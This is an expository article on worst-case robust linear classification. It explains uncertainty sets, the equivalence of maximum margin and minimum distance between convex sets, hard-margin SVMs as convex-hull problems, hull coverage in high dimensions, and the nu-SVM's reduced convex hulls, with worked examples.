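# Worst-case robust classification with uncertainty sets: convex hulls, ellipsoids and confidence regions

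## Choosing a boundary against the worst points of two sets

Worst-case robust classification is a family of methods for sorting inputs into two classes. Each method encloses each class in a set of points, then picks the boundary that does best against the pair of points, one from each set, that is hardest to separate. The family includes the support vector machine, a standard machine learning tool since the 1990s, and several less familiar methods from statistics and operations research. These methods differ mainly in the sets they use.

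All of them start from training data, a list of inputs with known classes. An input is a vector x of numbers, such as the readings from a blood test or the brightness of each pixel in an image, and its class is given by a label of +1 or −1. The task is to turn these examples into a rule that predicts the label of new inputs.

A linear classifier, about the simplest such rule, multiplies each number in x by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b (the bias), and predicts the sign of the total. This total, the score, is w·x + b, where w is the vector of weights. Inputs with a score of zero form the boundary, which is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and a "hyperplane" in general. The vector w is perpendicular to the boundary, and changing b shifts the boundary along w without turning it. When w has length one, the absolute value of an input's score is its distance from the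 boundary, and the sign gives the side.

Many boundaries can usually separate the same training data, so a learning algorithm needs a way to choose one. The more common way is to define a loss function, which penalises each bad prediction, and minimise its average over the training data. Kanamori, Takeda and Suzuki (2012), in *A Conjugate Property between Loss Functions and Uncertainty Sets in Classification Problems*, compare this with a second approach, which builds a set for each class and then looks for the best boundary between the two sets. They call these sets uncertainty sets, a term from robust optimisation.

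### The max-min problem

Robust optimisation is a way of making decisions that depend on a quantity nobody knows exactly. *Robust Regression over Averaged Uncertainty* (2023) describes it as fixing an uncertainty set, the set of values the quantity may take, and choosing the decision with the best worst-case result over that set, without assigning probabilities to the values. For example, a traveller who knows only that the trip to the station takes between 20 and 35 minutes, and who must not miss the train, leaves 35 minutes before it departs, however rarely the trip takes that long.

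In classification there are two uncertainty sets, U₊ for the positive class and U₋ for the negative one. Fix a direction w of length one and take a point x₊ from the first set and x₋ from the second. The number w·(x₊ − x₋) measures how far x₊ lies ahead of x₋ in that direction. The smallest such number over all pairs is the margin in direction w: if it is positive, an empty strip of exactly that width, at right angles to w, fits between the two sets. The problem is then to find the direction with the widest strip:

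maximise, over all w with ‖w‖ = 1, the minimum of w·(x₊ − x₋) over x₊ in U₊ and x₋ in U₋.

*A Unified Robust Classification Model* (Takeda, Mitsugi and Kanamori, 2012) starts from this max-min problem. The condition on the length of w is needed because doubling w would double every gap without moving the boundary. The bias b cancels out of the difference, so it can be chosen later.

For example, let U₋ be the disc of radius 1 around the origin in the plane, and U₊ the disc of radius 1 around the point (3, 4). Along the horizontal direction w = (1, 0), the centres are 3 apart and each disc extends 1 from its centre towards the other, so the margin is 1. Along the vertical direction w = (0, 1), the centres are 4 apart and the margin is 2. Along the line joining the centres, w = (0.6, 0.8), the centres are 5 apart and the margin is 3.

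### Why the widest gap equals the shortest distance

For the discs, 3 is also the ordinary distance between the two sets. More generally, suppose that both sets are convex (each contains the whole segment between any two of its points) and compact (bounded, with their edges included), and that they have no point in common. The minimum-distance problem is to find the closest pair of points, one from each set. If these points are a distance δ apart, the best value of the max-min problem is also δ, and the best w is parallel to the segment joining them.

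The proof uses the set D of all differences x₊ − x₋, where x₊ is in U₊ and x₋ is in U₋. For the two discs, D is a disc of radius 2 around (3, 4). D is convex and compact because U₊ and U₋ are, and it doesn't contain the origin because U₊ and U₋ share no point. The length of x₊ − x₋ is the distance between x₊ and x₋, so the point d* of D nearest the origin has length δ.

No direction can have a margin above δ. For any w of length one, the margin is the smallest value of w·d over all d in D, so it is at most w·d*. This is the component of d* in the direction w, so it is at most the length of d*, which is δ.

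It remains to find a direction that reaches δ, and w* = d*/δ does. Picture a circle around the origin that grows until it first touches D. It touches at d*, and the tangent line there is at right angles to d*. The claim is that all of D lies on that line or beyond it. Take any other point d of D and walk from d* a fraction t of the way towards it. By convexity the walk stays inside D, so it never comes closer to the origin than d* is:

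‖d* + t(d − d*)‖² = δ² + 2t d*·(d − d*) + t²‖d − d*‖² ≥ δ².

Subtracting δ² from both sides, dividing by t, and letting t shrink to zero gives d*·(d − d*) ≥ 0, or d*·d ≥ δ². Dividing by δ then gives w*·d ≥ δ. Every pair of points is therefore at least δ apart in the direction w*, so the maximum margin equals the minimum distance. No other direction achieves this margin, because w·d* reaches δ only when w is parallel to d*.

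Bremner (2008), in *The duality between maximum separation and minimum distance*, goes through the same two stages for more general ways of measuring length. His slides also describe the margin more physically, as the shortest movement that brings one set into contact with the other.

The two stages also provide a way to check whether a solution is optimal. The margin of any direction is a lower bound on the best margin, and the distance between any two points, one from each set, is an upper bound. If a direction's margin equals the distance between a pair of points, both the direction and the pair are optimal. For this reason, *Efficient Online Large-Margin Classification via Dual Certificates* (2025) calls the closest points "dual certificates" and builds a learning algorithm on them.

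To find the bias b, let x₊* and x₋* be the closest pair. For any x₊ in U₊, the difference x₊ − x₋* belongs to D, so w*·(x₊ − x₋*) ≥ δ = w*·(x₊* − x₋*), and therefore w*·x₊ ≥ w*·x₊*. This means that no point of U₊ lies further towards the other class, measured along w*, than x₊*. By the same argument, no point of U₋ lies further towards U₊ than x₋*. Placing the boundary halfway between these two points treats the classes equally and gives b = −w*·(x₊* + x₋*)/2. In the example, the closest points are (2.4, 3.2) and (0.6, 0.8), and their midpoint is (1.5, 2). The boundary is the line 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ = 2.5, which is the perpendicular bisector of the segment between them.

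There may be more than one closest pair. Two squares that face each other side to side have infinitely many. Reem and Censor (2024) show in *The best approximation pair problem relative to two subsets* that, with Euclidean distance, there is at most one closest pair if either set's boundary contains no line segment, or if no line segment in one boundary is parallel to a line segment in the other. The classifier is the same whichever closest pair is used, because D has only one point nearest the origin (the midpoint of two such points would be nearer still). All closest pairs therefore share the same difference d*, and with it the same w and b.

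Sbihi and Couellan (2022), in *Robust SVM Optimization in Banach spaces*, treat the closest pair as the outcome of a game. Two players each pick a point from their own set, the boundary goes halfway between the picks, and each player's payoff is the distance from the boundary to their own set. The picks are a closest pair if and only if neither player can gain by changing their own pick alone, and each player's payoff is then δ/2. They suggest that this could help where data are private, because each player needs to know only their own points.

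All of this requires the two sets to be disjoint. If they overlap, the origin is inside D and the problem becomes much harder to solve. The later comparison of the different sets covers this case.

### What the guarantee covers

With w* and b as above, every point of U₊ has a score of at least δ/2 and every point of U₋ has a score of at most −δ/2. So the classifier labels every point of both sets correctly, and each point is at least half the distance between the sets from the boundary. No linear boundary that separates the sets can be farther than δ/2 from both, because a boundary at distance r from each set would have a margin of at least 2r in its direction, and no margin exceeds δ.

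Vandenberghe and Skaf (2005) pose the problem in this form in a short program accompanying a textbook on convex optimisation. For 10 random points of one class and 6 of the other, the program finds half the margin, which is the largest t such that, with weights of length at most one, every point in the first class scores at least t and every point in the second scores at most −t.

The guarantee is deterministic and requires no assumption about how inputs are distributed within each set. Because of the margin, a point in either set can also move less than δ/2 in any direction and keep its correct label.

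Further out there is no guarantee. In the example, a positive input at (0, 2) has a score of 1.6 − 2.5 = −0.9, so the classifier gets it wrong. This does not contradict the theorem, which is about U₊, a disc of radius 1 whose centre is about 3.6 from (0, 2). The geometry does not show whether U₊ describes the positive class well.

Larger sets cover more inputs but can only shrink the margin. If the radius of the positive disc grows from 1 to 2, the margin drops from 3 to 2 and the boundary moves half a unit towards the negative class, from 2.5 to 2.0 along w. Takeda and colleagues warn that very large sets make the decision too conservative. Kanamori and colleagues go further and point out that the maximum margin for a fixed uncertainty set does not, in general, produce an accurate classifier. This seems right, because the boundary depends only on where the two sets come closest, whether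 one input in ten or one in a million falls near that place.

### Sets of inputs and sets of means

The proof works for any two disjoint convex compact sets, whatever their points represent. In practice, the points have represented two quite different things.

U₊ can be read as a region where individual inputs of the positive class may fall. Kanamori and colleagues give the example of two regions, each of which contains an input of its own class with probability 0.95. A later section explains how to build such regions. The guarantee is then about individual inputs, which are presumably what a user of the classifier cares about.

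Takeda and colleagues instead mostly treat each set as the possible locations of one representative point of a class, typically its mean. They assume that noise or measurement error makes the training data unreliable. U₊ then contains the possible means of the positive class. Because the score is linear, the score of the mean is the average score of the class. The guarantee is therefore that, if the true means lie in their sets, the positive class scores at least δ/2 on average and the negative class at most −δ/2.

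That is a much weaker statement, as an example with one measurement per input shows. Suppose that positive inputs follow a bell curve with mean 2 and standard deviation 2, and negative inputs follow one with mean −2 and the same standard deviation. With 400 training inputs per class, each mean can be estimated to within about 0.2, so the sets are the intervals from 1.8 to 2.2 and from −2.2 to −1.8. The intervals are 3.6 apart, the boundary falls at zero, and each mean is on the correct side, at least 1.8 from the boundary. Yet about 16% of the inputs in each class fall on the wrong side. With 40,000 training inputs per class, the intervals shrink to a tenth of their width and the distance between them grows to 3.96, but the error rate stays at 16%.

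Sets for single inputs would have revealed the problem. The central 95% of the positive class runs from about −1.9 to 5.9, and that of the negative class from −5.9 to 1.9. These intervals overlap heavily, so there is no positive margin. A classifier can therefore be mediocre even when the margin between two sets of means is large, and judging a guarantee requires knowing which kind of set it refers to.

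### Two meanings of "robust"

In this field, "robust" means protected against the worst case in a set. In statistics, the word has an older meaning, resistance to outliers (stray or corrupted data points). Takeda and colleagues say in a footnote that they use the word in the first sense and don't aim to improve tolerance of outliers.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) traces the difference between the two fields to the order of events. Robust optimisation guards against changes that come after the decision, when the classifier is already in use, so it has reason to be pessimistic. Robust statistics deals with contamination that entered the data before the decision, so the statistician can be optimistic about finding it and cleaning it up. Robust statisticians tend to like medians because a single outlier can drag the average of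 a sample arbitrarily far but barely moves the median.

The two aims can conflict. *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics* (2024) notes that a worst-case view tends to emphasise the cases with large losses, while classical robust methods suppress them. In the example of the two discs, suppose that one corrupted training input with a positive label lies at (1.2, 1.6), between the discs. Stretching U₊ to include it reduces the margin from 3 to 1 and moves the boundary one unit towards the negative class. A method from robust statistics would try to discard that point or give it less weight.

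## Convex hulls of the training data: the hard-margin support vector machine

The max-min problem requires convex sets, so the most direct choice of uncertainty set for a class is the convex hull of its training inputs, which is the smallest convex set that contains them. The hull consists of all weighted averages of the inputs, with non-negative weights that add up to one. In the plane, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the points. When the hulls of the two classes do not overlap, the hard-margin support vector machine (SVM) finds the best boundary between them. "Hard" means that no training point may lie in the gap between the classes.

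### From the widest gap to the closest points

Textbooks usually introduce the SVM without hulls. Carmichael and Marron (2017), in *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions*, write it as the problem

minimise ½‖w‖² over w and b, subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every training point i,

where yᵢ is the label of xᵢ. Positive points must therefore score at least 1 and negative points at most −1. Here w can have any length, and the size of a score is the distance from the boundary multiplied by ‖w‖. The hyperplanes with scores 1 and −1 are 2/‖w‖ apart, so the shortest w gives the widest gap. The square and the ½ only make the algebra easier.

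The hulls appear in the dual, a second optimisation problem with the same best value. To build it, give every constraint a price λᵢ ≥ 0 and form

L = ½‖w‖² − Σ λᵢ[yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) − 1].

If w and b satisfy the constraints, every bracket is at least zero, so L is at most ½‖w‖². Minimising L over all w and b, without the constraints, therefore gives a lower bound on the constrained minimum of ½‖w‖². The dual problem is to find the multipliers that make this bound as high as possible. Because the objective is convex and the constraints are linear, the highest bound equals the constrained minimum.

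The bias b enters L only through the term −bΣλᵢyᵢ. Unless Σλᵢyᵢ is zero, some choice of b makes L as negative as one likes, and the bound is worthless. The prices of the positive points must therefore have the same total as those of the negative points. Call this total s. Setting the derivative of L with respect to w to zero gives w = Σλᵢyᵢxᵢ, and putting this back into L leaves

Σλᵢ − ½‖Σλᵢyᵢxᵢ‖².

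Now divide every price by s to get αᵢ = λᵢ/s. Within each class, these new weights are non-negative and add up to one. The weighted average p of the positive points is thus a point of the positive hull, and the weighted average q of the negative points is a point of the negative hull. In these terms the bound is

2s − ½s²‖p − q‖².

For fixed p and q, it is highest at s = 2/‖p − q‖², where it equals 2/‖p − q‖². Maximizing this value means minimizing ‖p − q‖, which is the minimum-distance problem for the two hulls. If the closest points p and q are δ apart, then w = 2(p − q)/δ², which has length 2/δ. The gap 2/‖w‖ is therefore δ, in agreement with the general proof for convex sets.

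At the optimum, L equals ½‖w‖², so each product λᵢ[yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) − 1] is zero. A training point can have a non-zero weight only if its score is exactly 1 or −1. The points with non-zero weight are the support vectors, and they alone determine w.

The dual also has a practical advantage, which is that it uses the training inputs only through their inner products xᵢ·xⱼ. One can replace these with a kernel, a function that gives the inner product of two inputs after they are mapped into a space with many more dimensions. The boundary is then flat in the new space and usually curved in the original one, and the convex hulls are those of the mapped points.

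### Six points in the plane

Suppose the positive points are (2, 0), (2, 2) and (4, 1) and the negative points are (−1, 1), (−2, 0) and (−2, 2), so both hulls are triangles. A simple way to find the closest points is to keep one current point in each hull and move it towards a training point of the same class whenever this shortens the distance between the two current points. If the search starts with (2, 0) and (−1, 1), they are about 3.16 apart. The first point then moves towards (2, 2) and stops halfway, at (2, 1), where it is closest to (−1, 1) and the distance is 3.

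The certificate from the previous section shows that this is optimal. The first coordinate is at least 2 for every positive point and at most −1 for every negative point, so the margin in the horizontal direction is 3, the same as the distance. The boundary is the vertical line through the midpoint, x₁ = 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. In the SVM's scaling, w = (2/3, 0) and b = −1/3.

The three support vectors are (2, 0) and (2, 2), with a weight of ½ each, and (−1, 1), with a weight of 1. The point (2, 1) is the average of the first two. The other three points have zero weight. Moving (4, 1) to (400, 1) would not change the boundary.

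### Origins in the 1960s

Fradkov (2020) writes in *Early History of Machine Learning* that many sources credit the idea of the plane farthest from both hulls to a 1964 paper by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis in Moscow. The same year, Boris Kozinets in Leningrad published an algorithm that converges to the best plane while processing the training points one at a time. Mangasarian's 1965 paper, *Linear and Nonlinear Separation of Patterns by Linear Programming*, instead used linear programming to find both flat and curved separating surfaces. Yu (2021), in *Support Vector Machines (SVM)*, traces the version with w of length one to Rosen, also in 1965.

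According to *Further Reading*, an online companion to a textbook on the subject, all the main ingredients of the SVM were in use by the 1960s, but nobody combined them until 1992. In *Duality and Geometry in SVM Classifiers*, Bennett and Bredensteiner (2000) gave a rigorous account of the geometry and pointed out that fast nearest-point algorithms can train the classifier. The equivalence was already familiar by then. In *A Geometric Interpretation of v-SVM Classifiers*, Crisp and Burges call it clear for separable classes and refer to a 1997 talk by Bennett.

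### How much of a class its hull contains

Every point in a hull is an input, so the worst-case guarantee here applies to individual inputs. The guarantee's usefulness depends on the hull's coverage, which is the probability that a new input from the class falls inside the hull.

An identity named after the statistician Bradley Efron gives the answer. Suppose that n + 1 inputs of one class come independently from the same distribution, and that no two of them ever coincide. Set one aside and take the hull of the other n. The input set aside lies outside this hull exactly when it is a vertex, or corner, of the hull of all n + 1. The inputs are interchangeable, so each has the same probability of being a vertex, and these n + 1 equal probabilities add up to the expected number of vertices. Therefore

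probability that a new input falls outside the hull of n inputs = expected number of vertices among n + 1 inputs, divided by n + 1.

With a single measurement per input, the hull is the interval from the smallest training value to the largest. It always has two vertices, so a new input falls outside with probability 2/(n + 1), whatever the distribution. With 39 training inputs this is 5%, and with 999 it is 0.2%.

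The more measurements an input has, the more likely it is to be extreme on at least one of them. To be in the hull, a new input must at least lie within the range of the training data on every measurement. With 99 training inputs, the probability of this is 0.98 for any one measurement and 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, for 50 independent measurements. The probability of being in the hull is lower still, because the hull fills only part of the box these ranges define.

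If there are more measurements than training inputs, the coverage is zero for any distribution with a density. Two points span only a line and three points span only a plane, so the hull of n points has no volume in a space of n or more dimensions. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) concludes that computing the hull is useless in this case.

Far larger training sets do not increase the hull's coverage much. Suppose that the inputs are spread evenly over a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. For each training point xᵢ, draw the small ball that has the segment from the centre to xᵢ as its diameter. These small balls together contain the whole hull. Take any point z = Σαᵢxᵢ of the hull, with the centre as origin. Then Σαᵢ(z·xᵢ) = ‖z‖², so at least one xᵢ has z·xᵢ ≥ ‖z‖², which is the condition for z to lie in the small ball of xᵢ. Each small ball has a radius of at most ½, so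 it fills at most 1/2ᵈ of the large ball. The hull of n training points therefore covers at most n/2ᵈ of the large ball. In 100 dimensions, the hull of a million training points covers less than one part in 10²⁴.

Low dimension alone does not prevent new inputs from falling outside the hull. If the inputs lie on a circle, every input is a vertex of the hull, and a new one falls outside with probability 1 for any n. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) uses a two-dimensional picture of this kind to illustrate that prediction can require going beyond the hull even when the distribution does not change.

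### Measurements on images

Real data are not spread evenly over a ball, and photographs may occupy a small, well-behaved part of the space of all possible pixel values. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) tested this possibility in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*. They first used artificial data to determine which kind of dimension matters. When the points lay in a four-dimensional flat subspace, adding further dimensions around it did not change the coverage. But the number of points needed for a given coverage grew exponentially with the dimension of the whole space when they lay on a curve that wound through it, even though a single number specifies a position on the curve.

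Balestriero and colleagues then turned to images from MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (small colour photographs) and ImageNet (more than a million larger photographs). They used a neural network trained on ImageNet to convert each image into 512 numbers. They picked 10, 20 or 30 of these numbers at random and counted how many test images fell inside the hull of the training images.

| Test images inside the hull | 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 30 numbers |
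|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

These are hulls of the whole training set, with all classes together. The hull of a single class is smaller, so its coverage can only be lower.

Balestriero and colleagues quote a theorem that slightly more than 2^(d/2)/d points in a ball are enough for the points' convex hull to contain nearly every new point. This cannot be right, because a set of 2^(0.6d) points exceeds that threshold, yet by the small-ball argument its hull fills at most a fraction 2^(−0.4d) of the ball. More points are needed than the theorem states, which strengthens the conclusion Balestriero and colleagues draw.

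Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, found that every test image in MNIST and CIFAR-10 lies outside the convex hull of its training set when all the pixels are used. The CIFAR-10 test images also lay outside the hull when he represented each image by the 64 values in a layer near the output of a trained network. In pixel space, the farthest CIFAR-10 test image was about 3,500 units from the hull, roughly a quarter of the hull's diameter of 13,621. Two training images were on average 4,838 units apart. When he shuffled the pixels at random, the distances to the hull grew by orders of magnitude.

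Although the test images lie outside the hull, their position relative to it is not arbitrary. Yousefzadeh cites his earlier work with Furong Huang, in which a test digit's distances to the hulls of the ten classes were enough to predict the label for more than 98.5% of the MNIST test set, using 100 numbers per image.

The margin extends the SVM's guarantee slightly beyond the hulls. In the six-point example, where half the margin is 1.5, a positive input at (1, 1) is outside the triangle for its class but still gets the correct label. The number of inputs this adds depends on the margin, and Efron's identity does not help determine it.

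### Why few support vectors mean few errors

SVMs can still predict very well on such data. In *Escaping the Convex Hull with Extrapolated Vector Machines*, Haffner trained hard-margin SVMs on the 60,000 training digits of MNIST, and the best one misclassified only 117 of the 10,000 test digits. Vapnik gave an argument that explains how this is possible without any coverage.

Take n + 1 training points of both classes, drawn independently from one distribution, and suppose that their hulls do not overlap. Remove one point, train on the other n, and test the result on the point removed. If that point was not a support vector, the closest pair of the two hulls does not depend on it and is still available. Removing a point cannot bring the hulls closer together, so the pair is still the closest. The boundary has therefore not moved, and the removed point is on the correct side of it, as before.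 Only support vectors can produce errors in this test. Since each of the n + 1 points is equally likely to be the new one,

expected error rate after training on n points ≤ expected number of support vectors among n + 1 points, divided by n + 1.

This is Efron's argument with support vectors in place of vertices. The difference matters because most vertices of a hull do not face the other class. An input is still classified correctly if it falls outside its own class's hull on the side away from the other class, or only slightly outside on the near side.

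The two counts can be far apart, as they are for the six points. All six are vertices, so each lies outside the hull of the other points in its class, and the leave-one-out estimate of coverage is zero. Three of the six are support vectors, so Vapnik's count allows up to three leave-one-out errors, but there are none. Without (2, 2), the closest points are (2, 0) and (−1, 1), and the boundary tilts to 3x₁ − x₂ = 1, which leaves (2, 2) on the positive side. Removing (2, 0) gives the mirror image of this case. Without (−1, 1), the boundary moves to x₁ = 0, and (−1, 1) is still to the left of it.

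The dimension does not appear in the bound. Cortes and Vapnik, in *Support Vector Networks*, report that the ratio of support vectors to training points can be as low as 0.03 on real problems, in a transformed space with a billion dimensions. Chervonenkis (2015) recalls another result from the 1960s that does not involve the dimension. It states that training examples numbering of the order of D²/ρ² are enough for good test performance, where ρ is the distance between the hulls and D measures the size of the data.

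But the bound is often very loose. One of Haffner's SVMs used 15,746 of the 60,000 training digits as support vectors, which gives a bound of 26%, but its actual error rate was 1.19%. *Hyperdisk Based Large Margin Classifier*, by Cevikalp and Triggs, reports face recognition experiments with five training images per person, in which 198 of the 200 training images were support vectors. The bound is then 99%, but the SVM's error rate on the test images was about 10%. Vapnik's argument explains why good predictions do not require coverage, but it does not explain most of the accuracy in these experiments.

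Unlike the worst-case guarantee, the bound based on the number of support vectors also requires the new input to be interchangeable with the training points, which means it must come from the same distribution. If a hospital replaces its scanner, or someone alters an input on purpose, the bound no longer applies. Even without such changes, it holds only on average over possible training sets, so a particular classifier can do worse.

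### Stretching the sets beyond the data

In the earlier paper *Large Margin Classifiers Based On Convex Class Models*, Cevikalp and Triggs argue that natural classes almost always extend beyond the convex hulls of their samples, so the SVM overestimates the gap between them and may get the direction of the boundary wrong. They accept that the usual performance bounds still hold, but hope that sets larger than the hulls, and closer to the true extent of the classes, will give somewhat better boundaries.

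Haffner's extrapolated vector machine (XVM) extends the line segment between every pair of points in a class beyond both ends, by η times the distance between them. The extended segments must stay on their own class's side of the margin. In any direction w, this moves the edge of a class towards the other class by η times the width of the class in that direction. In the six-point example, the positive triangle is 2 wide and the negative one 1 wide, measured horizontally. With η = ½, the positive edge moves from 2 to 1 and the negative edge from −1 to −0.5. The margin shrinks from 3 to 1.5, and the boundary moves from 0.5 to 0.25, away from the more spread-out class.

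On MNIST, with η = 1 and a polynomial kernel of degree four, the XVM reduced the errors from 117 to 103. Haffner describes this as the lowest error rate until then for a method with no built-in knowledge that the inputs are images. The XVM used about four times as many support vectors, which made its predictions slower.

The larger sets may not explain all of the improvement. Haffner measured progress in training by the ratio of the current margin to the current distance, which reaches 1 at the optimum. The 103 errors came from stopping at a ratio of 0.5, well short of the best boundary for the stretched sets. Stopping at 0.75 gave 110. Still, at 0.75 the XVM made fewer errors than the SVM with all six kernels for which he reports both results, so the improvement was consistent on these data. A closely related variant gave no significant improvement on news articles, forest types or breast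 cancer records.

Cevikalp and Triggs instead allow negative weights, as long as the weights add up to one. Two points then generate the whole line through them, and three generate a plane. The resulting set, called the affine hull of the class, extends to infinity, so the method needs more dimensions than there are independent directions in the data. In the six-point example, each affine hull is the entire plane, so no boundary can separate them. The hyperdisk avoids this by keeping only the part of the affine hull inside the smallest ball around the training points. In the example, the hyperdisks are a disc of radius 1.25 around (2.75, 1) and a disc of radius 1 around (−2, 1). They are 2.5 apart, and the boundary is again at 0.25.

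The face recognition experiments used 8,190-pixel pictures of 40 people. With five training images per person, the affine hulls identified 92.6% of the test images correctly, the hyperdisks 92.3% and the SVM 90.2%. With ten or more, all three were about equally accurate. Similarly, on artificial data with 300 dimensions, the affine hulls and hyperdisks were more accurate than the SVM with 75 and 100 training points per class, but less accurate with 150 or more. Cevikalp and Triggs found the hyperdisks more accurate than the SVM on 10 of 11 data sets, mostly by small amounts. On the USPS collection of handwritten digits, for example, the hyperdisks were 95.7% accurate and the SVM 95.4%.

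Some of the other comparisons are too small to count for much. *Large Margin Classifiers Based on Affine Hulls* (Cevikalp, Triggs and colleagues, 2010) reports 97.4% accuracy for affine hulls and 94.9% for the SVM at recognising people in videos, a difference of one video in a test set of 39.

Where these methods did help, a likely explanation is the direction of the boundary. To find w for two affine hulls, one takes the difference between the class means and removes every direction in which the training images vary within either class. If one person's pictures differ mainly in lighting, for example, the score ignores that kind of change in lighting, even when the change is larger than any in the training data. Better coverage cannot be the reason, because the five-image experiment had only 200 training images in a space of 8,190 dimensions. Affine hulls and hyperdisks built from so few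 points have no volume, just like convex hulls, and a new photograph almost certainly lies outside them.

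## Reduced convex hulls: the nu-SVM

The hard-margin SVM has no solution when the hulls of the two classes overlap. Suppose the positive point (4, 1) in the six-point example moves to (−1.5, 1), perhaps because of a recording error. It now lies inside the triangle of the negative class, so the distance between the hulls is zero and no line puts every training point on its correct side.

Cortes and Vapnik dealt with this by letting points fall short of the required score at a price. Their method, now known as the C-SVM, is to

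minimise ½‖w‖² + CΣξᵢ, subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

The shortfall ξᵢ of point i is zero if the point reaches the required score and grows linearly below it, a penalty known as the hinge loss. The constant C sets the weight of this penalty, but a value such as C = 10 does not show how many training points will fall short. Schölkopf, Smola and colleagues (2000), in *New Support Vector Algorithms*, replaced C with a parameter ν (the Greek letter nu) that is a fraction of the training points.

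### The objective and its dual

For m training points, the nu-SVM solves the problem

minimise ½‖w‖² − νρ + (1/m)Σξᵢ, subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

The required score is now a variable, ρ. The term −νρ lowers the objective as ρ increases, and the last term penalizes points that score below ρ.

The dual shows which uncertainty sets belong to this problem. Give each constraint on a score a price αᵢ ≥ 0 and each constraint ξᵢ ≥ 0 a price βᵢ ≥ 0, and form

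L = ½‖w‖² − νρ + (1/m)Σξᵢ − Σαᵢ[yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) − ρ + ξᵢ] − Σβᵢξᵢ.

As with the hard-margin SVM, minimising L without the constraints gives a lower bound on the original minimum, and the largest such bound equals that minimum. L is linear in b, ρ and each ξᵢ, so the bound is −∞ unless their coefficients are zero. For b this means Σαᵢyᵢ = 0, so the multipliers αᵢ have the same total in both classes. For ρ it means Σαᵢ = ν, so each class has a total of ν/2. For ξᵢ it means αᵢ + βᵢ = 1/m, so no αᵢ can exceed 1/m. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives w = Σαᵢyᵢxᵢ, which reduces L to −½‖Σαᵢyᵢxᵢ‖².

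Now divide every αᵢ by ν/2. The new weights γᵢ = 2αᵢ/ν add up to one in each class, and none of them exceeds 2/(νm). If p and q are the weighted averages of the positive and negative points, then w = (ν/2)(p − q) and the bound is

−(ν²/8)‖p − q‖².

It is highest when p and q are as close together as possible. Kanamori and colleagues conclude from the same derivation that the nu-SVM is a minimum-distance problem whose uncertainty sets are reduced convex hulls. A reduced convex hull is the set of weighted averages in which no point's weight exceeds a fixed cap. Here the cap is 2/(νm), so a larger ν gives smaller sets.

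As Crisp and Burges point out, a reduced hull can have a different shape from the full hull. A triangle loses its corners and becomes a hexagon when the cap falls below 1. At a cap of ½ it is an upside-down triangle whose corners are the midpoints of the original sides. At ⅓ only the mean of the three points is left.

In the overlapping example, ν = 2/3 gives a cap of 2/4 = ½. The reduced positive hull is the triangle with corners (0.25, 0.5), (0.25, 1.5) and (2, 1), and the reduced negative hull has corners (−1.5, 0.5), (−1.5, 1.5) and (−2, 1). The closest sides of the two triangles are vertical and span the same heights, so the hulls are 0.25 − (−1.5) = 1.75 apart and w is horizontal.

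### Setting the offset separately

The natural boundary between two disjoint convex sets runs halfway between their closest points. That would be the line x₁ = −0.625, but the nu-SVM's boundary is x₁ = 0.

To see why, recall that a price can be non-zero only if its constraint holds with equality. A point whose weight lies strictly between zero and the cap has αᵢ > 0 and βᵢ > 0. The second inequality makes its shortfall zero, and the first then makes its score exactly ρ or −ρ, depending on its class. Take the closest pair (0.25, 1) and (−1.5, 1). The stray point (−1.5, 1) has a weight of ½ in the first average, and (2, 0) and (2, 2) have ¼ each. In the second, (−1, 1) has ½, and (−2, 0) and (−2, 2) have ¼ each. Since w = ⅓ × (1.75, 0) = (7/12, 0), the points with weight ¼ require

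(7/12) × 2 + b = ρ and (7/12) × (−2) + b = −ρ.

Hence b = 0 and ρ = 7/6. The score equals ρ on the line x₁ = 2 and −ρ on the line x₁ = −2. The stray point falls 3.5 units short of its line, and (−1, 1) falls 1 unit short.

Crisp and Burges showed that, in general, the two boundaries differ by half the cap times the difference between the two classes' total shortfalls, measured as distances. In the example, this is ¼ × (3.5 − 1) = 0.625.

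The separate offset keeps the nu-SVM's boundary from following the stray point. The halfway line does follow it, because the closest point of the positive hull is an average that gives the stray point half the weight. If the stray point moves on to (−4, 1), the halfway line moves to x₁ = −1.25 and misclassifies (−1, 1) as well, while the nu-SVM's boundary stays at zero. Schölkopf and colleagues prove that small movements along w of a point with a positive shortfall do not change the boundary, under a condition on the other support vectors. The condition does not seem necessary here, because such a movement changes the length of w but not its direction, and multiplying b and ρ by the same factor keeps all the other points in the same position relative to the boundary and the two lines.

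Crisp and Burges conclude that w and b have separate justifications. They suggest that one could take w from the reduced hulls and then search along it for the value of b that gives the fewest training errors.

### What ν controls

Schölkopf and colleagues call any training point with a positive shortfall a margin error. Such a point is either on the wrong side of the boundary or on the correct side but too close to it. They proved that, as long as w is not zero, at most a fraction ν of the training points are margin errors and at least a fraction ν are support vectors.

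Both halves follow because the multipliers αᵢ sum to ν and none exceeds 1/m. A margin error has ξᵢ > 0, so βᵢ = 0 and αᵢ = 1/m. At most νm points can have this value, since their sum cannot exceed ν. Each support vector contributes at most 1/m, so at least νm of them are needed to reach ν. Because the multipliers in each class sum to ν/2, the same argument limits each class to νm/2 margin errors. In the example, νm is 4, and there are two margin errors, one in each class. The closest pair used above has six support vectors, and other closest pairs have as few as four.

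As the training set grows, the fractions of support vectors and margin errors both converge to ν with probability 1, provided that no single input has positive probability and the kernel satisfies a smoothness condition. They converge to the same value because only points exactly on the two margin lines can be support vectors without being margin errors, and the fraction of such points shrinks to zero.

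Not every ν between 0 and 1 is usable, because the weights in the smaller class must be able to add up to one. If m₊ and m₋ are the numbers of positive and negative points, this requires min(m₊, m₋) × 2/(νm) ≥ 1, so ν can be at most 2·min(m₊, m₋)/m. With 10 positive and 90 negative points, the limit is 0.2. At the limit, the reduced hull of the smaller class contains only the class mean.

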